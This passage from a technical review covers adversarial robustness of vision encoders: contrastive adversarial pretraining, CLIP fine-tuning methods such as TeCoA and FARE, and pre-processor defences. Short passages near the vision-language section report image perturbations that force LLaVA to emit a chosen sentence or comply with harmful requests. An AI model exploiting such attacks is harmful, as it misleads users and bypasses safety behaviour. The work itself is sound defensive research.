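The self-supervised advantage looks larger after linear probing on other datasets. Averaged over nine classification tasks and all the attacks, MoCoV3 kept 40.3% accuracy and the supervised backbone kept 31.2%, the lowest of the eight backbones. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which was higher on these tasks for six of the seven self-supervised backbones than for the supervised one.

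Under the 40-step attack at 1/255, the advantage depends on the task. Every backbone's accuracy fell below 1% on photographs of aircraft and of cars. On Caltech-101, a set of images of everyday objects, MoCoV3 kept 14.8% accuracy and the supervised backbone kept 1.2%. This is the study's best evidence that standard self-supervised pretraining can pass on some robustness, though MoCoV3 still lost most of its 92.9% clean accuracy.

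On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the order reversed under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.25/255. The supervised backbone kept 42.8% on CIFAR-10 and 24.5% on CIFAR-100, more than any self-supervised backbone.

A backbone's vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicted its vulnerability after linear probing, with a correlation of 0.94 between the shares of accuracy lost. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only eight models, but it is consistent with the argument that a linear layer inherits the weaknesses of its features.

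After ordinary full fine-tuning, the correlation for attacks computed on each image fell to 0.36, and the gap between supervised and self-supervised models narrowed. Under the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, SwAV went from the weakest of the eight models, with 19.4%, to the strongest, with 79.9%. The attack's budget was tiny, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that clean fine-tuning destroys robustness at 8/255. For single-pattern attacks the correlation stayed at 0.93, which agrees with Ban and Dong's observation that fine-tuning changes the early layers least.

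In segmentation, where a model assigns a class to each pixel, the advantage almost disappeared. Çağatan and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 by the overlap between predicted and true regions in the Pascal VOC photographs. With frozen backbones, the supervised model's score fell from 74.2 to 16.5 under attack, and the self-supervised models fell from between 75.6 and 77.9 to around 20. When the backbones were trainable, the supervised model had the highest score under attack. (That model was a ready-made one, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

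Object detection gave mixed results. With frozen backbones on a pedestrian dataset, four self-supervised models scored above the supervised one under attack and three scored below it. On COCO, a larger dataset with many kinds of object, the supervised model was the least robust, but SimCLR was only half a point better. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the large components added for segmentation and detection matter more than the backbone. That would explain why all the models failed to about the same degree in segmentation, but Çağatan and colleagues didn't test it by attacking the components separately.

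### How to attack an image without a label

Adversarial contrastive pretraining pairs an image with an attacked version of itself. An ordinary attack can't produce that version because it pushes the prediction away from a correct label, and contrastive pretraining has no labels.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attacked the identity of the image instead. Their method, RoCL, starts by transforming an image x at random in two ways, giving two views, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$. The encoder and a small extra network, the projector, turn each view into a vector of 128 numbers. The attacker then changes the first view to increase the contrastive loss:

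$$t(x)^{i+1}=\mathrm{proj}\Big(t(x)^{i}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\,\ell_{\mathrm{con}}(t(x)^{i},\,t'(x),\,\text{other images})\big)\Big)$$

This is ordinary PGD with the contrastive loss in place of the classification loss. Suppose the first view of a horse has a similarity of 0.9 to the second view of the same horse, 0.1 to a picture of a dog and 0 to a picture of a truck. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is about 0.31. If the attack lowers the similarity to the second view to 0.2 and raises the similarities to the dog and the truck to 0.7 and 0.1, the encoder places the first view closer to the dog than to the second view, and the loss rises to 1.51.

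The developer then updates the encoder and the projector to pull the attacked view back towards the clean views of the same image and push it away from the other images. After pretraining, the developer discards the projector, and the user trains a classifier on the encoder's features.

Kim and colleagues tried attacks that maximise quantities other than the contrastive loss. An attack that only lowered the cosine similarity between the two views gave the finished model 9.3% robust accuracy, compared with 40.3% for the contrastive loss. Maximising the squared distance between the views gave similar robust accuracy (40.1%) and higher clean accuracy (88.4% instead of 83.7%). The attack therefore doesn't need to push the image towards other images in the batch, although Kim and colleagues prefer the contrastive version.

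*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar method, ACL, at about the same time. ACL takes two random views of each image and creates an attacked version of each. One contrastive loss matches the clean pair and another matches the attacked pair, and the two losses are weighted equally. All four views share the network's weights except those for batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales features using their average and spread. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so ACL keeps a separate set of normalisation weights for each and uses the attacked set by default when fine-tuning and testing.

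### Results on CIFAR

The results looked very good before anyone tested the models with AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues found that, under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a linear probe had 0.6% robust accuracy on a standard SimCLR backbone and 40.3% on a RoCL backbone. Adversarially training the last layer raised the RoCL result to 47.7%, compared with 44.5% for a network trained with ordinary adversarial training and 48.0% for one trained with TRADES, both of which used labels throughout training.

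*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) retested both methods and introduced a third, AdvCL. For reference, it also included a backbone adversarially trained with labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, at 8/255.

| Pretraining | Linear probe: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Adversarial full fine-tuning: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
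|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 79.8 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 79.9 | 49.9 | 46.2 |
| RoCL | 79.9 | 39.5 | 28.4 | 81.0 | 51.4 | 47.9 |
| ACL | 77.9 | 42.9 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvCL | 80.9 | 50.5 | 42.6 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 49.8 |

Fan and colleagues trained linear probes on clean images, and AdvCL's advantage over the supervised backbone depended on the attack. It was six points under PGD-20 but only a third of a point under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 11 points for RoCL, eight for AdvCL and two for the supervised backbone. Hua and colleagues' linear probe on Stanford Dogs fell by about as much as RoCL's. Plain PGD apparently misses errors that AutoAttack finds in some linear probes, so a PGD result for a linear probe is suspect even at 20 steps.

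Fan and colleagues also tested AdvCL with more PGD steps and larger perturbation budgets, and it kept its lead over the other methods. These tests are a reasonable check for gradient masking, but they would not have revealed the eight-point gap.

On CIFAR-100, AdvCL's linear probe also roughly matched the supervised backbone under AutoAttack (19.8% versus 19.5%), but its clean accuracy was two points lower. So adversarial contrastive pretraining at its best gave about as much robustness as adversarial training with labels. That is an achievement for a method that uses no labels, but it offers no robustness advantage to a developer who has them.

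Adversarial linear probing raised the four backbones' accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 to 3.6 points. AdvCL again did best, with 52.0%. RoCL reached 43.1%, below both the supervised backbone's 46.8% and the 47.7% that Kim and colleagues had reported for RoCL.

With adversarial full fine-tuning, all three contrastive methods beat the supervised backbone by 1.7 to 3.6 points under AutoAttack. The methods differ less here, probably because the user now changes every weight. Jiang and colleagues found that the benefit also shrinks in a larger network. Compared with starting from random weights, ACL raised PGD accuracy by 3.5 points for ResNet-18 and by 1.3 points for the larger WideResNet-34-10.

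Pretraining without labels helps most when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues used the labels of only 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, about 500 in total. They trained a classifier on these, used it to guess the remaining labels, then adversarially trained on all the images. The final model, which started from an ACL backbone, had 75.7% clean accuracy and 50.7% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 41.9% and 30.5% for the best earlier method without pretraining. With 10% of the labels, the gap in robust accuracy was less than a percentage point. This approach still requires adversarial training on the full set of images, so it saves a great deal of labelling but little compute.

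### What AdvCL adds

Fan and colleagues wanted a backbone that would stay robust after ordinary linear probing, without the user having to generate any attacks. They made three changes to the earlier methods.

RoCL and ACL attack randomly transformed views of an image, which may be small crops with strange colours, whereas a real attacker changes the whole picture. AdvCL therefore keeps the two random views clean and adds an attacked version of the original image as a third view.

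AdvCL also adds a view that contains only the image's high-frequency components, which are rapid variations such as edges and fine texture. It uses a Fourier transform to separate these from smooth variations, such as a gradual change in the brightness of the sky, which it removes. Fan and colleagues cite earlier findings that learning from high frequencies helps networks generalise and that attackers concentrate their changes there. The view should teach the encoder to use fine detail in a way that agrees with the whole image.

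The remaining addition is a set of pseudo-labels. Contrastive training treats every image as its own class, so it pushes apart two photographs of horses as readily as a horse and a truck, although a classifier needs to group the horses together. AdvCL takes a standard network that was pretrained on ImageNet without labels, uses it to compute features for the new images, sorts the images into clusters by those features, and uses each image's cluster number as its label. During pretraining, AdvCL attacks the images to make the encoder predict the wrong cluster, then trains it to predict the right one. Because nobody knows in advance how many classes the downstream task will have, AdvCL repeats the clustering with 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters and trains a separate linear classifier for each.

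The ablations suggest that, of the three changes, attacking the original image improves robustness the most. With linear probes on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy (accuracy under PGD attack) to 50.2%, compared with 42.1% to 43.5% when the random views were attacked. Adding the high-frequency view raised it by another 0.3 points, which could easily be noise. Removing the pseudo-labels from the complete method lowered robust accuracy from 50.5% to 48.9% and clean accuracy from 80.9% to 77.7%.

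Most of the gain therefore comes from attacking the whole image, the simplest of the three changes. But AdvCL scored eight points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, and Fan and colleagues ran their ablations only with PGD. Part of the seven-point gain might disappear under AutoAttack.

The pseudo-labels don't depend much on the extra ImageNet data. When the network used for clustering was trained only on CIFAR-10, ten clusters gave 50.1% robust accuracy, close to the best result.

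### Transfer to a second dataset

In the CIFAR results so far, the developer pretrained on the same images that the user later classified, but a foundation model has to work on images the developer never saw.

Kim and colleagues pretrained RoCL on one CIFAR dataset and trained a classifier on the other. With pretraining on CIFAR-100 and the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 73.9% and robust accuracy was 18.6%. A RoCL backbone pretrained on CIFAR-10 reached 83.7% and 40.3%, so changing the pretraining data cut robust accuracy by more than half but clean accuracy by only about ten points. In the opposite direction, robust accuracy was 15.3%. Both robust accuracies were slightly higher than those of an earlier supervised method with a larger network, which reached 17.7% and 11.6%.

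Fan and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10 with AutoAttack. With linear probing, robust accuracy was 25.7% for AdvCL, 25.3% for ACL, 22.3% for supervised adversarial training and 18.7% for RoCL. AdvCL also had the highest clean accuracy, at 63.7% compared with about 55% for the others. In this test, AdvCL and ACL passed on about three points more robust accuracy than supervised adversarial training. One plausible reason is that a network trained on labels discards information those labels don't require.

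Adversarial full fine-tuning raised AdvCL's robust accuracy on STL-10 to 34.7%, nine points higher than with linear probing. The supervised backbone reached 33.1%, ahead of both ACL and RoCL. After pretraining on CIFAR-100, ACL narrowly beat AdvCL with linear probing, but AdvCL came first with full fine-tuning. The methods' ranking is therefore less stable than it appears in the CIFAR-10 table.

These transfers are also easy, because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes and all three datasets contain small photographs of animals, vehicles and objects. The results provide very little evidence about robustness on medical scans or satellite images, where a user might reasonably want to use a public backbone.

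### The compute is still there

Adversarial contrastive pretraining is still adversarial training, because the developer has to attack the current model at every update. It does remove the need for labels and let many users share one robust backbone.

We can estimate the compute in the same way as for supervised training, with one forward pass through the encoder as the unit. An ordinary contrastive update runs two views forwards and backwards, which takes 6 units. ACL uses 6 units for its clean pair, 20 to attack the other two views with five steps each, and 6 to train on the attacked pair. The total is 32 units, or about 5.3 times the ordinary update.

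ACL's pretraining also lasted 1,000 epochs. By this count, it took as much compute as roughly 1,400 epochs of supervised adversarial training with ten attack steps, while such runs on CIFAR-10 usually last a few hundred epochs at most. For a single task with labels, ACL therefore needs more compute than supervised adversarial training to produce a robust classifier.

To save compute, *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) runs adversarial training only on a subset of images selected as especially useful for robustness. Çağatan and colleagues credit this method, RCS, with making ACL practical on ImageNet. Training on a tenth of the data would cut the compute for each epoch's attacks and updates to a tenth, but selecting the images also takes compute. Robustness benefits from more data than ordinary accuracy does,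 so a badly chosen subset could lose much of the robustness that the training is meant to produce.

Wang and colleagues adversarially pretrained ΔCLIP on web-scale data, going well beyond ImageNet without using a subset. ΔCLIP belongs to the same family of methods because CLIP's training is also contrastive. The captions it trains on describe what an image contains, so two pictures of horses with similar captions end up with similar features. This may reduce the mismatch that AdvCL's pseudo-labels were meant to fix.

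Even so, label-free adversarial training has tended to perform worse than supervised adversarial training. According to Çağatan and colleagues, Luo and colleagues later attributed this gap to the strong random transformations that contrastive learning uses. Luo and colleagues changed the transformations during training and reported results comparable to those of supervised methods. Their explanation is consistent with AdvCL's large gain from attacking the untransformed image.

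Another way to reduce the compute is to learn good features first and make them robust afterward. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) does this with a method called DeACL. The developer first pretrains a teacher encoder in the standard way, without attacks, and then adversarially trains a student encoder to reproduce the teacher's features. The student has a fixed target for each image, so it doesn't have to discover useful features and learn to resist attacks at the same time.

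Suppose that the first stage takes 1,000 epochs and the second 100, with five attack steps. The first costs 6,000 units per image. In the second, each update costs about 17: ten for the attack, six to train on the clean and attacked images and one to compute the teacher's features. That makes 1,700 units, for a total of 7,700 compared with ACL's 32,000. (This is our estimate for an assumed schedule, not a measured time.)

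For a user who starts from a public model, the first stage, pretraining, is already done. Only the 1,700 units remain, about a twentieth of what ACL requires. But the student can only be as useful as the features it copies. If the teacher recognises an aircraft by a faint texture that an attacker can erase within the perturbation budget, the student cannot both match the teacher and resist the attack.

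## Can one short adversarial fine-tune of an encoder serve many tasks?

A developer can make a public encoder robust by briefly fine-tuning it on adversarial images, then release it for others to use with ordinary training or no training at all. This approach is the main rival to methods that avoid adversarial training, because the fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining.

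### Sharing the compute

*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) points out that only the source model needs adversarial training. Others can then download it and fine-tune it on clean images, using the same compute as for a standard model.

Suppose that the shared run takes U units of compute, a user's ordinary fine-tuning takes c, and adversarial fine-tuning takes m times as much. With N users, separate adversarial runs take Nmc and the shared approach takes U + Nc, so sharing saves compute when

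$$N>\frac{U}{(m-1)\,c}$$

For example, a developer might adversarially fine-tune an encoder for two passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million images, with ten attack steps per image. Each image takes about eight times the compute of an ordinary update, including a pass through the original encoder for reference, so the whole run is equivalent to about 19 million ordinary updates. A user who trains on 5,000 images for 50 epochs makes 250,000 updates, and attacking the images would add the equivalent of 1.7 million more. The shared run therefore saves compute if there are at least twelve such users, or at least two if each has 50,000 images.

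Adversarial pretraining from scratch would need far more users than a short adversarial fine-tune to make up for its added compute. Training the original CLIP took 32 passes over 400 million images. Using ten-step attacks throughout would add as much compute as about 51,000 of the smaller users would save in total.

Users may also want a robust encoder for its clean accuracy. Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned the last few blocks of ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on six datasets of small images. When fine-tuned on 400 photographs of house numbers, the best robust network reached 62.0% clean accuracy and the standard one 37.3%. With all of CIFAR-10, the gap was only half a point. The benefit is surprising because the robust network had been 18 points worse on ImageNet. Utrera and colleagues did not attack the fine-tuned models, so "transfer better" in the paper's title refers only to clean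 accuracy.

### Training against class names

CLIP is a natural candidate for sharing across tasks because it can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ produce vectors in the same space. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a horse", and the classifier picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. A new task needs only new phrases, so one robust image encoder could serve any number of tasks.

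Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which adversarially tunes the image encoder against the phrases for a training dataset's classes. For an attacked image z with correct class y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))\big)}$$

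where $t_k$ is the phrase for class k. The attacker changes the image to increase this loss, and the developer updates the image encoder to reduce it. The text encoder stays fixed. Mao and colleagues report an average gain in robust accuracy of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The original training was mild, with two attack steps and a budget of 1/255.

TeCoA also damages the encoder. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which adds two penalties to the TeCoA loss to limit this damage. Both use the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. One compares the tuned and original models' class probabilities for the attacked image. The other compares the tuned model's class probabilities for the attacked and clean images.

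They tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder on TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, and tested it at 1/255. The table gives average accuracy (%) across TinyImageNet and 15 unseen datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0 | 17.4 | 1.7 | none |
| TeCoA | 47.0 | 27.0 | 10.3 | 551 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7 | 32.0 | 17.9 | 849 |

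PMG-AFT recovered about two thirds of the clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost, and its lead in robustness was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD. In an ablation, the comparison with the original model raised clean accuracy by 11.3 points but robust accuracy by only 1.5. Adding the comparison with the clean image then raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. (These robust accuracies are all under PGD.)

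The paper mentions both two-step and ten-step attacks in training, but the timed TeCoA runs almost certainly used two steps. TeCoA took 2.35 times as long per epoch as ordinary fine-tuning, which took 234 seconds. The formula from the discussion of compute gives a ratio of 2.3 for two steps and 7.7 for ten.

### Keeping the original features

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found two faults in the TeCoA loss. It uses only the phrases for the training classes, so training can distort how the encoder's output relates to any other text. It also depends only on the cosine, which ignores the length of the image vector. Training could double the length of one image's vector and halve another's without changing the loss. This wouldn't affect a zero-shot classifier, but many vision-language assistants use the vector without normalising its length, and their language models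 were trained with the original lengths.

Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and trains the new encoder φ to minimise

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attacker looks for the allowed image z whose features under the encoder being fine-tuned are furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image x. Fine-tuning then moves z's features back toward those original features. DeACL similarly trains a student to match a standard teacher's features under attack, but here the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher.

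The loss therefore controls both robustness and compatibility. If it is at most $d^2$, the new encoder's features for every attacked version of an image lie within $d$ of the original encoder's features for the clean image. This includes the new encoder's features for the clean image, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. By the triangle inequality, an attack can move the new encoder's features by at most $2d$, which bounds the adversarial sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues.

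Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small feature changes preserve zero-shot classification. For any text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

The full theorem puts the length of the longer vector in the denominator, which gives the tighter bound. If the original vector has length 10 and tuning moves it by 0.5, no cosine can change by more than 0.1. This holds even for text the developer didn't know in advance, a guarantee TeCoA lacks. The same algebra works when an attacked image z replaces x as the new encoder's input, so the bound also covers attacks.

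The theorem's guarantee depends on the gaps between the classes' cosines. If each cosine can change by up to 0.1, the answer is guaranteed to stay "horse" rather than "dog" only if the cosine for "horse" is more than 0.2 higher. CLIP's cosines are small even for correct classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports an average of 0.285 between ImageNet photographs and the phrases for their correct classes. Most gaps are probably well below 0.2, so the theorem guarantees an unchanged answer for most images only if the features move very little.

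It also covers only images on which the loss is low. FARE trains on ImageNet photographs, so its training does not ensure that the encoder keeps its original features on other kinds of images, such as satellite images.

### Accuracy on unseen datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally. That is plausible, because two epochs are about 0.02% of the images CLIP saw in pretraining, and each image takes roughly ten times the usual compute.

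The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet and average accuracy (%) across 13 datasets not used for tuning. The number after each method is its training budget.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 2/255 | Unseen, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
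| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

A short fine-tune clearly transfers a good deal of robustness to new tasks. The robust accuracies may be slightly too high, because Schlarmann and colleagues ran only the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks. On ImageNet, both methods are well below the 59.68% of the best ordinary-sized model on the leaderboard. Adversarial pretraining on web data, as in ΔCLIP, gives more robustness but takes far more compute.

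FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly in clean accuracy, where it leads by about seven points on the unseen datasets at either training budget. At 4/255, it leads by only half a point in robust accuracy, and almost all of that comes from one dataset, PCAM. The task in PCAM is to decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, and a classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50%, with or without an attack. The FARE encoder tuned at 4/255 did about the same, scoring 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. We calculate that the average robust accuracy without PCAM is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

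Results also varied widely around the average. With the same FARE encoder at 4/255, robust accuracy was 74.4% on STL-10 but 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft variants. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above guessing. An encoder fine-tuned with FARE still works fairly well on everyday photographs like those in ImageNet, but anyone who works with satellite or medical images should test it on their own data first.

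### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues also replaced the encoder in LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of it. The table shows LLaVA's results on COCO, where it writes captions, and VQAv2, where it answers questions. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. VQAv2 scores are percentage accuracy.

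| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE kept most of LLaVA's ordinary ability. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the FARE loss uses only the encoder's summary vector, while LLaVA uses the vectors for individual image patches from an earlier layer. Early experiments had suggested that training on the summary vector alone was enough. But the robust encoder made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. LLaVA's score on POPE, a test of such hallucinations, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

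In another test, the attacker had a harder goal, which was to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With a budget of 4/255 and 10,000 attack steps, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts against the original encoder and on none against the encoders tuned at that budget. With only 500 steps, it succeeded much less often against the original encoder, so a short test would have made the defence look unnecessary. LLaVA still made many errors on attacked images with the tuned encoders, and its accuracy on VQAv2 fell by more than half under the untargeted attack.

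Robust encoders also helped LLaVA resist images designed to make it comply with harmful requests. An attack with a budget of 16/255 raised harmful responses from 12 to 24 out of 40 with the original encoder and from 13 to 15 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

### Richer captions

Waseda and colleagues argue that both TeCoA and FARE train against the wrong attacks. A TeCoA attack lowered the average cosine similarity between an image and its class phrase from 0.285 to 0.120. The similarity with a detailed caption fell only from 0.313 to 0.203, so the image's embedding still held much of its content. FARE attacks the whole feature vector without regard to what the features mean.

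QT-AFT uses a vision-language model to describe each ImageNet image in about 50 words. The attacker tries to move the image's features away from the original ones, as in FARE, and to make the image match its own caption less well than the captions of other images. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to counter both changes.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 16 unseen datasets for ViT-B/16 at 4/255.

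| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 43.1 | 23.6 |
| FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| QT-AFT with class names | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| QT-AFT with captions | 51.6 | 25.8 |

PMG-AFT's advantage in clean accuracy disappeared here, perhaps because Waseda and colleagues improved on TeCoA's original training settings but kept PMG-AFT's. Using captions instead of class names raised QT-AFT's robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered it by 1.5 points, which suggests that descriptions of colour, shape and size help the encoder with classes it hasn't seen.

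The gain is less certain for larger encoders. With ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% robust accuracy and FARE averaged 25.5%. The order again depends on PCAM, where FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack, while QT-AFT fell from 60.7% to 28.4%. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by about 0.8 points. The two methods performed about equally well inside LLaVA and a similar assistant.

Tuning ViT-B/16 took about ten hours on one A100 GPU. Writing the captions took about ten days on two A100s, or 48 times as many GPU-hours. A smaller captioning model finished in three days on one GPU, and the encoder tuned with its captions had an average robust accuracy only 0.3 points lower. Developers can also reuse the captions for later encoders. Tuning ViT-L/14 took about six days on four GPUs, nearly 60 times the GPU-hours of ViT-B/16. It needs only around five times the compute per image, so most of the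 increase probably comes from the training setup.

Waseda and colleagues found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers were significantly stronger than those computed with 16-bit numbers, which save time and memory. One likely reason is that very small gradients round to zero in 16 bits, so the attack can't use them to choose how to change the image. This would be a form of gradient masking caused by the test itself. Schlarmann and colleagues also describe 32-bit attacks as stronger but say they need more computation. In their tests on assistants, they ran 16-bit attacks first and used 32 bits only on the images where those attacks had failed. Robust accuracies from different papers may therefore differ partly because of precision, even when the attack has the same name and budget.

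Researchers in 2026 are still looking for better ways to keep the tuned model close to the original. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AdvFLYP, which tunes on image-caption pairs from the web and matches the original model's features and predictions. Web images are more varied than ImageNet, so this might reduce losses like the one on EuroSAT. The paper's own method, TRAG, uses the text encoder's responses around each image to decide how to restrict changes in that image's features. FARE instead penalises changes of the same size equally, whatever their direction.

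### Attackers can download the encoder too

When models share an encoder, an attack computed on one can also work on the others. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo, another assistant that uses CLIP, and showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell to 25.5 with the original encoder but was 108.8 with FARE, about as high as on clean images. However, this test used attacks computed on the standard encoder. If many companies adopted the same robust encoder, attackers would compute their images on that one instead.

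ZePAD, the 2026 defence by Lei, Yang and Zhang, aims to protect many downstream tasks with a single round of adversarial tuning. The "zero sacrifice" in the paper's title refers to accuracy on clean images, which adversarial fine-tuning can lower. ZePAD is meant to stop attackers who have the public encoder but not the finished classifier, like the attacker in Ban and Dong's experiments. It doesn't cover attackers who can use the finished classifier's gradients, as those in the FARE accuracy tables could, so its robust accuracies aren't comparable with FARE's, even at the same attack budget.

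### Does the robustness survive the user's own training?

TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE and QT-AFT were tested with the tuned encoder frozen, either for zero-shot classification or inside an assistant. Many users also want to train on their own data, and how much robustness they keep depends on how much of the encoder they change. Hua and colleagues found that a robust backbone stayed robust after linear probing on clean data but lost almost all its robustness after full fine-tuning on clean data.

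This conflicts with the results of Utrera and colleagues, who got the best clean accuracy by retraining one to three blocks, not just the last layer. They cite earlier work that found robustness declines as users fine-tune more layers. A user who follows their advice may gain accuracy but lose some of the robustness that was the reason for downloading the encoder. A developer who has to change the encoder's weights could apply FARE afterwards, as Schlarmann and colleagues suggest for assistants whose training updates the encoder, but each such model would need another adversarial fine-tuning run.

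In-context learning avoids the problem because the user adapts the model without changing any weights. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, a theoretical ICLR 2026 paper, shows that a transformer adversarially pretrained on many classification tasks can classify robustly on a new task when given clean labelled examples in its input, so the user never has to generate an attack. The analysis covers only single-layer linear transformers, which are far simpler than CLIP's encoder. The work on Gaussian mixtures discussed earlier reaches a similar conclusion for deeper but still simplified models. Both analyses assume adversarial pretraining, so they support the idea of a shared robust model but don't show that a short adversarial fine-tune of a standard one would be enough.

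## Can a small pre-processor trained on its own protect a frozen foundation model?

Even a short adversarial fine-tune has to run every attack step through the encoder it is changing. A pre-processor trained on its own could avoid this. It rewrites each image before the foundation model receives it, and if the rewriting removes the attacker's changes, the foundation model can stay as its developer released it. But an attacker who knows about the pre-processor will look for changes that survive the rewriting, or that the rewriting makes worse.

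### Earlier pre-processors

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, put a single adversarially trained auto-encoder in front of several pretrained classifiers. They report robust accuracy at least as high as when the classifiers themselves are adversarially trained. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, the auto-encoder also improved robustness by at least 45% for a classifier not used to train it. They claim this full independence from the classifier only for those two datasets of small greyscale images.

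A pre-processor can also make a classifier less robust. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested existing pre-processors in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. An attacker with full knowledge of both networks could often fool the combination more easily than the classifier alone.

The cause was partly that developers had trained these pre-processors on attacks computed against the frozen classifier. Those attacks stay fixed during training, so none of them target the pre-processor itself. In one test, the attacked images were an average distance of 7.51 from the originals before pre-processing and 18.68 after, because the attack made the pre-processor add more noise than it removed.

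Zhou and colleagues therefore recompute the attacks against the pre-processor and the classifier together, but update only the pre-processor. Their attack disrupts the features in a middle layer of the classifier, and an extra loss keeps the rewritten pixels close to the original image so that the pre-processor also works with other classifiers. Each attack step now passes through the classifier, which is practical for the ResNet-18 they used but much less so for a large foundation model. According to Liu and colleagues, a later pre-processor by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) also needs the classifier during adversarial training. In *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*, Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022) also tried to defend pretrained networks against white-box attackers.

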